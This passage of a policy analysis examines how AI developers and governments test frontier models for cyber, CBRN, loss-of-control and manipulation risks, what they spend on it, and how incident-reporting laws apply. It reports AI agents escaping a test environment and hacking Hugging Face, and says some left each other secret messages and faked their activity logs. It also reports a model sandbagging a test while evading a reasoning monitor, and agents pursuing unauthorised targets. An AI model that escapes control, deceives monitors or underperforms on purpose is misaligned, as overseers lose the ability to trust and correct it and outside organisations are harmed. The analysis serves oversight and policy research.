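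OpenAI also cites physical obstacles. These are a good reason to give nuclear weapons less attention than biological ones, but a weaker reason to do the same for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need neither fissile material nor a secret weapon design. A company could study the danger of radiological weapons with ordinary experts in radiation safety, although these weapons would also probably kill far fewer people.

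Governments are better placed than companies to test AI models for nuclear risks, but the order that gave the US Department of Energy that task is no longer in force.

### Cyber offence and the decision of August 2026

A company can test hacking more directly than any other danger on the list, because software in a laboratory is the same as software in use. Testers can observe whether the model gains control of the target.

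OpenAI had rated its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts, it concluded that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for the unreleased Astra. It announced this the following day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

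OpenAI did not wait for proof. The possibility alone led it to:

- pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules
- isolate test environments and restrict the model's access to networks and tools
- strengthen the encryption and protection of the model's weights
- monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and interrupt high-risk activity
- arrange for government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model

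Stronger evidence followed over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated, because in one case Astra failed to use the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered from its training data. OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws.

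The most important evidence came from attacks on real products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and asked it to break into each. The threshold concerns what a model can do without human help, so the experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or point out dead ends. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy they had provided lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took Astra another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

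On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, although the evidence was not clear-cut. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts had described two successful break-ins, which is arguably fewer than "many" systems. Still, tests show only the minimum a model can do, and Astra might do more with better tools or more time. It was reasonable for OpenAI to err on the side of caution, because it would otherwise have released the model with weaker safeguards.

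The decision delayed Astra, but OpenAI released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills. In tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

The size of the harm played little part in this. One of the disasters OpenAI used to plan its safeguards was a break-in to the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". That could be far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

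Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking, but the company still tests for it. In its September card, Anthropic reported results from four sets of cyber tests, including ExploitBench, and said Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. A company may therefore test for harms that its voluntary definition of catastrophe leaves out.

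### Loss of control

Tests for loss of control check whether a model could escape human oversight and whether it tends to try. OpenAI added a test of this tendency after agents running a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Testers gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems that the models could attack instead. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

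That is a large improvement, but the tests covered only one kind of situation. A few days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a note that an absence of failures in these tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason might behave differently elsewhere.

The results on ability were less encouraging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide this. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring system that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

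This matters for every other category, because a low score on a biology test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI had instructed Astra to deceive the monitor, so the result shows Astra's ability to deceive rather than its tendency to. Monitoring worked much better in a separate test of sabotage, where Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that could see its actions as well as its reasoning.

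The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and did not complete the tests in which the model uses tools on its own, so it made no claim about how well people can monitor Astra overall.

Anthropic combines its tests into a broader argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides this argument into eight claims, one of which is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Critics can challenge the reasoning more easily because they can see which claim new evidence weakens. The conclusion is still a judgement expressed in words. By September, Anthropic rated the risk as "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

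### Automated AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic test for automated AI research mainly because their own policies call for it, and they do so in very different ways.

OpenAI tests the model on research tasks. In one test, it gave Astra 41 real faults from the company's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, more than Sol did but below the level OpenAI associates with its High threshold. Other tests cover tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI noted that success at that scale doesn't show that a model could design and run the training of a leading model.

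Anthropic looks at how its models affect its own research. In September, it decided that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold because the model had neither doubled the pace of progress nor come close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. This method measures the danger directly, but it can detect acceleration only after it has begun, and much of the evidence comes from inside the company.

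The method led to a dispute in November, when Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. He cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold is 2. The estimate and the threshold may not measure quite the same thing, because Anthropic counts progress in what models can do, and researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make twice as much progress. But if the true figure could be anywhere up to 3, a precise threshold does little to settle whether a model is below it, and Anthropic has to decide what to do when an estimate's range includes the threshold.

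### Harmful manipulation

Until April 2025, OpenAI tested how well a model could persuade or manipulate people before releasing it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) then removed persuasion from the framework, leaving the company to address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes critics who thought the timing was poor. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated content, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" (large language models). Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments.

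An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, defended the decision. He considered manipulation hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A test of persuasiveness alone would not resolve that ambiguity, because a model needs some of the same skills to talk someone out of smoking as to talk someone out of voting.

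The EU's Code of Practice soon required OpenAI to address the subject again, in its compliance document of May 2026. But OpenAI calls its approach to the subject "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release, so the Code's effect on the company's testing is less clear than its effect on what the company wrote.

Anthropic shows that some testing before release is possible. Its announcement of its compliance framework did not list manipulation, but the framework sets two tiers for manipulation. A model reaches the first tier if it can automate more than half of the technical steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled people. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships and exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

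For the test, Anthropic simulated several social media platforms. The model could create accounts, publish posts and track how they performed, while the platforms banned accounts and limited how often it could post. In one scenario, the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to find divisions within a country's population and inflame them with emotional messages. Anthropic used versions of its models with less safety training and ran each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the median scores at the hardest level, out of a maximum of 32.

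| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier, but the company called the result "inconclusive" for two reasons. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold. Claude also simulated the people the model tried to influence, and posts that sway simulated voters may not affect real ones. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test and strengthening its safeguards in the meantime. The fully trained versions of its models refused both tasks.

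The second reason is sound, because the tier depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their new beliefs. The first is less reassuring, because when a model reaches the top of a test, its developer has less reason to rule out the danger. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help with known biological weapons even though it isn't certain that they can, and OpenAI did much the same with Astra's hacking skills. But when Anthropic was unsure about manipulation, it treated the threshold as not crossed.

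Researchers could close part of the gap with real volunteers. They might ask 500 people for their views on a local recycling scheme, have half discuss it with a model and half with a person, and repeat the questions a month later. That would measure lasting persuasion on a harmless subject, but it would not measure deception very well, because volunteers know that someone may be trying to change their minds.

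Monitoring reveals things that no such study would, as OpenAI says, but it begins only once the model is in use, and a company can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Anthropic's test shows before release whether a model can run hundreds of posts and accounts and recover when a platform bans some of them, though not whether a campaign would work. A company could use the test to check for those abilities and monitoring to learn the rest.

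In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's frameworks listed manipulation. Some companies also test whether a model refuses to help with manipulation, which is different from testing whether it could help. Anthropic gave 300 harmful requests about elections to Mythos 5.1, which responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them. That result measures how well the safeguards work against straightforward requests, but it is little evidence of what someone could do with the model after getting past them.

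### How firmly companies commit to testing

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, assesses how much companies have promised to do about each danger they list. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

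Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
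| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The lowest figure in the last column is for analysis and evaluation, the part most closely connected with testing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests this is because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, while some methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI don't exist yet. That makes the weak governance scores harder to excuse. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, although internal audit is a long-established practice.

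These percentages are based on what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. For example, Anthropic runs hacking tests that its current voluntary policy doesn't require, and it could stop them without breaking that policy. The researchers looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and the percentages don't measure how many dangers a company tests for. The comparison with aviation is also demanding, since that industry had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

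Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published new documents since the study, but it isn't clear whether these would score higher. OpenAI's compliance document covers more risks, which should help with risk identification, but it sets no tiers for manipulation or nuclear weapons. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that explain its reasoning in detail, but its rewritten policy drops the promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors do.

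## Where do testing money and staff go?

AI companies publish little about what they spend on testing each risk, so any comparison of testing budgets is incomplete. Governments publish more, in budgets, contract notices and job advertisements. The EU has divided its money for outside testing into roughly the same categories that the Code of Practice uses for risks. The UK, which has a far larger testing body, was already paying for biology and hacking tests in 2024, before the final Code or California's SB 53 existed.

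### The EU AI Office

The AI Act gives the Commission the power to evaluate models itself, and in 2025 its AI Office invited bids for contracts to help it do so, split into six lots. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the lots' values. SamuelK works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

| Lot | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
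| Cyber offence | €2.0 million | 22% |
| CBRN | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Software for testing models as agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the same total, €9.08 million. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a July 2025 listing of the tender, gives €9.33 million, so the final sums may differ slightly.

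The four risks that Code signatories must always assess get €6.8 million, or 75% of the total. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech, get as much as manipulation, even though the Code lets each company decide whether they are systemic.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, has the same title as the law and sets similar tasks for each of the five risk lots. Contractors run workshops to model the risk and propose thresholds, develop tests that the Commission keeps private, and brief officials on new developments. They also carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request. The thresholds could matter because companies that follow the Code set their own, and the AI Office will need some basis for telling a company that its thresholds are too lax.

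FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. The work will last three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The group includes SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, whose researchers scored the companies' safety frameworks. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028. The whole tender averages about €3 million a year over three years.

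The AI Office is also recruiting. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that the office will have about 40 contract posts in 2027 for enforcing the AI Act, if the budget allows. The posts cover the whole Act and include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so only some of the recruits will test frontier models. The office also wants technical experts, including specialists in "loss of control, CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation", which are the Code's four risks. The Commission doesn't say how many specialists it wants for each risk.

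### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has much more money. Before the government announced a large increase in October 2026, AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It doesn't break that headcount down by risk. One of its teams covers both cyber and autonomous systems, so even a breakdown by team wouldn't fully separate the staff working on hacking from those working on loss of control.

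The UK AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When the government changed the name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* reproduces part of the announcement, which mentions a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the national security community.

The contracts suggest that the new name confirmed the institute's existing priorities more than it changed them. In 2024, the institute paid for a laboratory trial in biology and a set of automated chemistry and biology tests. In October 2024, it awarded a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities (AISI, 2025). In January 2025, a month before the name changed, DSIT chose a company to build a simulated network for hacking tests.

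Later contracts were larger. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records £5 million for research and evaluations by the UK arm of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. AISI also continued its research on persuasion after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, and it prominently features its study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*.

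The government announced much bigger sums in October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million across four security programmes, including £130 million for two cyber defence schemes. The remaining £285 million matches the £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for AISI reported in Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026).

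Most of this money is for defence. The new £100 million biosecurity lab, for example, will use AI for detection, which is different from testing whether a model could help an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the lab with up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes. That is one of the few public figures for what either company contributes to work on a particular risk, although it isn't a testing budget.

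### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, the US centre within NIST, has less funding than AISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's funding as $11.0 million and describes a request to raise it to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year. AISI's £66 million was worth about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates, roughly eight times CAISI's existing budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to congressional appropriators, puts CAISI's share at $10 million of the $55 million that Congress provided for NIST's AI research.

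The same request would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI was a priority for the administration. Congress was still considering the request in June 2026. According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, a bipartisan draft bill would authorise far more for CAISI, $100 million a year for three years, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

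Gates and Szakal list what the larger budget would support, including work on cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese frontier models. They don't mention loss of control or manipulation. The work on Chinese models appears in the request alongside the aim of American "technological and marketplace dominance", and doesn't come from any definition of severe harm.

### The AI Safety Fund

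AI companies also pay for some research jointly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In late 2024 the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (text, images and other material that AI produces). The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients of grants totaling more than $5 million.

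You can't always tell from a grant's topic whether it pays for a test. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that watch AI agents for scheming, and the California Institute of Technology received money to detect a kind of protein-based biological threat. Both projects develop safeguards rather than tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that other grants supported testing, including a virology benchmark that SecureBio helped to create.

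The fund's rules also influence what researchers propose. fundsforNGOs, a grant-listing website, reported that biosecurity and cybersecurity projects could receive $350,000 to $600,000 and last up to one year. A team could build a set of test questions within those limits, but would struggle to follow volunteers for two years to see whether a model had changed their beliefs. The fund has now made two rounds of grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems.

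### What different tests cost

UK contract notices give some of the few public prices for tests. DSIT (2025) hired a company to build a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model can attempt an attack from start to finish. The company also had to supply an automatic grader, a working solution to every task and estimates of the skill a person would need. DSIT's *Cyber Evaluations* covers a similar range for critical infrastructure.

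*Human Uplift Studies* (DSIT, 2024) describes a trial in which people with different levels of biology expertise did a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a leading language model or a human expert. DSIT (2025) paid for a series of studies on how much models help people with cyberattacks. Another DSIT contract (2025) pays for volunteers and a platform for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. An AISI notice describes the automated chemistry and biology tests.

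| What the money bought | Price |
|---|---|
| Automated chemistry and biology tests | £400,000 |
| Cyber range for a company network | £999,600 |
| Cyber range for critical infrastructure | £590,500 |
| One run by GPT-6.2 Astra on a different cyber range | $168 (median) |
| One laboratory uplift trial in biology | £210,281 |
| A series of cyber uplift studies | £692,955 |
| Volunteers and a platform for 40 to 60 studies | £5 million |

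AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, as a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt used about $50 of computing power, according to a December 2026 AISI blog post about the range.

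Automated tests are therefore expensive to build and cheap to repeat:

cost per model = (cost of building the test ÷ number of models tested) + (runs per model × cost per run)

Suppose a range costs £999,600 to build and each model gets 12 runs at £125 (about $168) each. If the range stays useful for 50 models, testing costs about £21,500 per model. If it is useful for only five, because models soon beat it every time, testing costs about £201,400 per model, close to the price of the laboratory trial. The low price of a run can therefore be misleading when models improve quickly.

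None of these notices lists a separate price for expert red-teaming, but its main cost is specialists' time. For comparison, if all ten team members in the crop-disease exercise that Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.1 worked the full 16 hours, they spent 160 hours on it. At an assumed £150 an hour, their time would cost £24,000, before the cost of preparing the exercise and grading the plans. Most of this cost recurs with every model, unlike the cost of building a range.

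Human trials are also slow. DSIT's contract for cyber uplift studies ran for nine months, long enough for developers to replace the models the volunteers were using. A company can repeat an automated test within days. The Code calls for lighter evaluations at set points during development, and a signatory could hardly recruit and train new volunteers for each one.

Manipulation is especially expensive to test because its effects on each person may be small. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

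people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who would give a certain answer, and d is the difference that researchers want to detect. If p is about 50%, detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, as might occur in a trial of novices planning an experiment, takes about 45 people in each group. Detecting a change of two percentage points in voters' opinions, which could change the result of a close election, takes 10,000 in each group. DSIT's plans reflect this gap in sample size, with an average of 200 people in an uplift study and up to 25,000 in a study of AI's effects on people.

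The supply of qualified contractors may also affect where the money goes. DSIT received 18 bids for its £5 million contract on cyber and autonomous capabilities, but only two for the laboratory biology trial. A public body with money to spend before the financial year ends will find it easier to buy tests that many organisations can provide.

### Do definitions direct budgets?

The evidence suggests that definitions influence how a regulator divides its testing budget more than how much governments spend overall. The EU tender is the best example of a definition influencing spending. The AI Office cited its powers under the Act to justify the tender, and four of the five risk lots match risks on the Code's list. Without the Act, the Commission would have had much less reason to pay for model evaluations.

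It is less certain that the Code's list caused the division into lots. The drafters had settled on the four risks by March 2025, a few months before the tender was listed in July, but the AI Office was responsible for both the Code and the tender. Some of the same experts were also involved in both, since Technopolis had helped the AI Office prepare the Code before winning the sociotechnical work. The list and the lots could both reflect what the AI Office and these experts already considered most dangerous.

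In the UK, funding for testing came before the binding definitions. DSIT announced its laboratory biology trial in August 2024, almost a year before the final Code. The UK could have been acting on the concerns that governments named at Bletchley in 2023, which included biotechnology and cybersecurity. DSIT took bids for cyber uplift studies until 23 August 2024, even though the Seoul ministers had left cyberattacks out of their examples of severe risks that May. The notice for those studies refers to threats that AISI had prioritised and doesn't cite a legal definition.

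The United States partly shows what happens to testing when a government drops its definition. Testing for biological and cyber threats continued after Biden's order was repealed in January 2025. SecureBio (2026) reports that it won a contract from CAISI for biological evaluations before it won its part of the EU's CBRN lot, so two governments with very different rules were paying the same specialists. Loss of control, the third danger in Biden's order, is missing from CAISI's later priorities. The repeal may have contributed, but the new administration had different priorities anyway, and its officials decided on both the repeal and CAISI's priorities.

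Recent incidents may have led to more funding than any definition has. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the UK's October 2026 announcement of an extra £120 million for AISI to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. That is more than ten times the value of the EU tender.

Tests can also influence definitions. OpenAI tracks only dangers it can measure, so a cheap, convincing test makes a danger more likely to enter the company's main list. Staff then have a reason to spend more on testing it.

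Listing a risk in an official document may do little to guarantee money for testing it, as harmful manipulation shows. The Code treats manipulation as equal to the other three risks, but the EU's €1.2 million lot for it is a third smaller than the one for CBRN. DSIT's contract for volunteers works out at £83,000 to £125,000 per study, excluding design and analysis. At that price, the whole EU lot would pay for volunteers in roughly ten studies, with nothing left for the other work it covers.

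Spending on tests for nuclear and radiological risks is harder to assess. Biden's order, the Code and all three state laws name these weapons, but the EU funds tests for them only as part of the CBRN lot, and the UK contracts and CAISI's request refer to chemistry and biology. Governments may be spending more in secret on testing AI for nuclear risks.

The state laws could have their largest effect inside companies. If a developer promises a biology trial in its framework, California's SB 53 requires it to pay for one. Companies don't publish what they spend on each risk, so researchers can't tell whether the law has changed budgets since it took effect on 1 January 2026.

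## When does harm have to be reported?

Companies assess systemic or catastrophic risk before harm occurs, but a different set of definitions determines whether they must tell the authorities after something goes wrong. The EU calls a reportable event a "serious incident", and the US state laws call it a "critical safety incident". A single death can count under either term, so in that respect the threshold for reporting is much lower than for a catastrophe. Even so, California officials concluded that a widely discussed 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, did not have to be reported.

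### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
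- "serious harm to property or the environment"

The word "indirectly" means that the system doesn't have to be the immediate cause of the harm. If a chatbot persuades a patient to stop taking heart medicine and the patient dies, the death could be a serious incident that the company has to report. But the company may never have had to test for this danger, which might not be a systemic risk because much weaker chatbots also give bad medical advice.

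Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but does not specify a number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. These deadlines also apply if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

| Kind of harm | Deadline for the first report under the Code |
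|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, so the deadlines don't follow the seriousness of the harm. They may instead reflect what officials can still do. A warning about a continuing attack can help other organisations defend themselves, while a report of a death mostly helps to prevent another. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

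### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53 has a narrower list. In AGORA's copy of the act, a critical safety incident is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, if this leads to "death or bodily injury"
- harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it kills or physically injures someone
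- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

The last clause doesn't apply if the deception happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

The loss-of-control clause applies even when there is only one victim and the injury isn't serious. The catastrophe clause uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. If a terrorist followed a model's expert advice and killed 40 people with a chemical weapon, the developer would, on a plain reading, have nothing to report, because the toll is too small for the catastrophe clause and the model has not escaped anyone's control. Oddly, if a model running a warehouse ignored an order to stop and broke one worker's wrist,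 the developer would have to report it.

Property damage alone rarely has to be reported. An escaped model that destroyed $900 million of data without injuring anyone would meet neither clause. The act's loss-of-control clause doesn't mention property or damage, although two summaries suggest it does. Gluck adds "or loss of property" to the clause, and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a duty to report when loss of control leads to "injuries or damages".

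The requirement that someone die or be injured was a late addition. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that amendments added it to the clauses on weights and loss of control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made in response to opponents, and described it as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Without this requirement, any loss of control of a frontier model would have been reportable.

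A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Read literally, the 24-hour rule misses some emergencies in which nobody has been hurt yet. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. If a model escaped into a hospital's computers and started changing drug doses, the rule would not apply until a patient was injured or died, unless the model had also deceived its developer. A responsible company would raise the alarm anyway, and other laws might require it to, but an emergency rule should apply before anyone is hurt.

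The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that decides an event doesn't qualify has no duty to tell the state or explain why, so officials may never see the borderline cases that companies have ruled out. Members of the public, including a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into, can also file reports. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

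The duty to report applies to every developer of a frontier model, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold. But according to Gluck's comparison, the attorney general can seek fines for a missed report only from large developers. The act encourages but doesn't require reports about models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer.

### Shorter deadlines in New York

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, covers the same kinds of incident as California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report them to the Department of Financial Services. As Gluck explains, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

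When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a developer's engineers find strong signs on 1 March that an escaped model injured someone at a factory, and the company confirms this on 20 March. In New York, the report would probably be due on 4 March. California's act doesn't define "discovering", so the company could argue that its 15 days began on 20 March and ended on 4 April.

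Gluck also says that New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, which could make the deception clause harder to apply, but the same comparison describes the two states' definitions as identical. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the company's test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

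The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. The site also describes an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. The investigators reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

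OpenAI limited the scope of that investigation. It covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that sponsored SB 53, praised the report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

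Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Meta reported unauthorised access to outside systems too.

More cases came to light in the autumn. In November, four nonprofits sued five AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The nonprofits say the companies were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of such events. This is one side's account, but even dozens would be well above the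 number of incidents the companies first made public.

### Did California's law cover the breaches?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that legislators had not intended SB 53 to make companies report every cybersecurity incident. Mission Local reports that the act did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

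The table applies each clause to the Hugging Face breach.

| Clause in SB 53 | What fits | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Hugging Face stores many models' weights | No reported death or injury |
| Catastrophe | The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control | No sign of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of the agents | No reported death or injury |
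| Deception | Some agents reportedly faked activity logs | Whether this was aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, and whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The state's conclusion is easy to defend for the first three clauses but harder to defend for the deception clause. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when the Hugging Face breach happened. If the agents deceived the company's own monitors during that test, the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Mission Local describes the reporting rules more narrowly, as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would rule out the breach because it happened during one.

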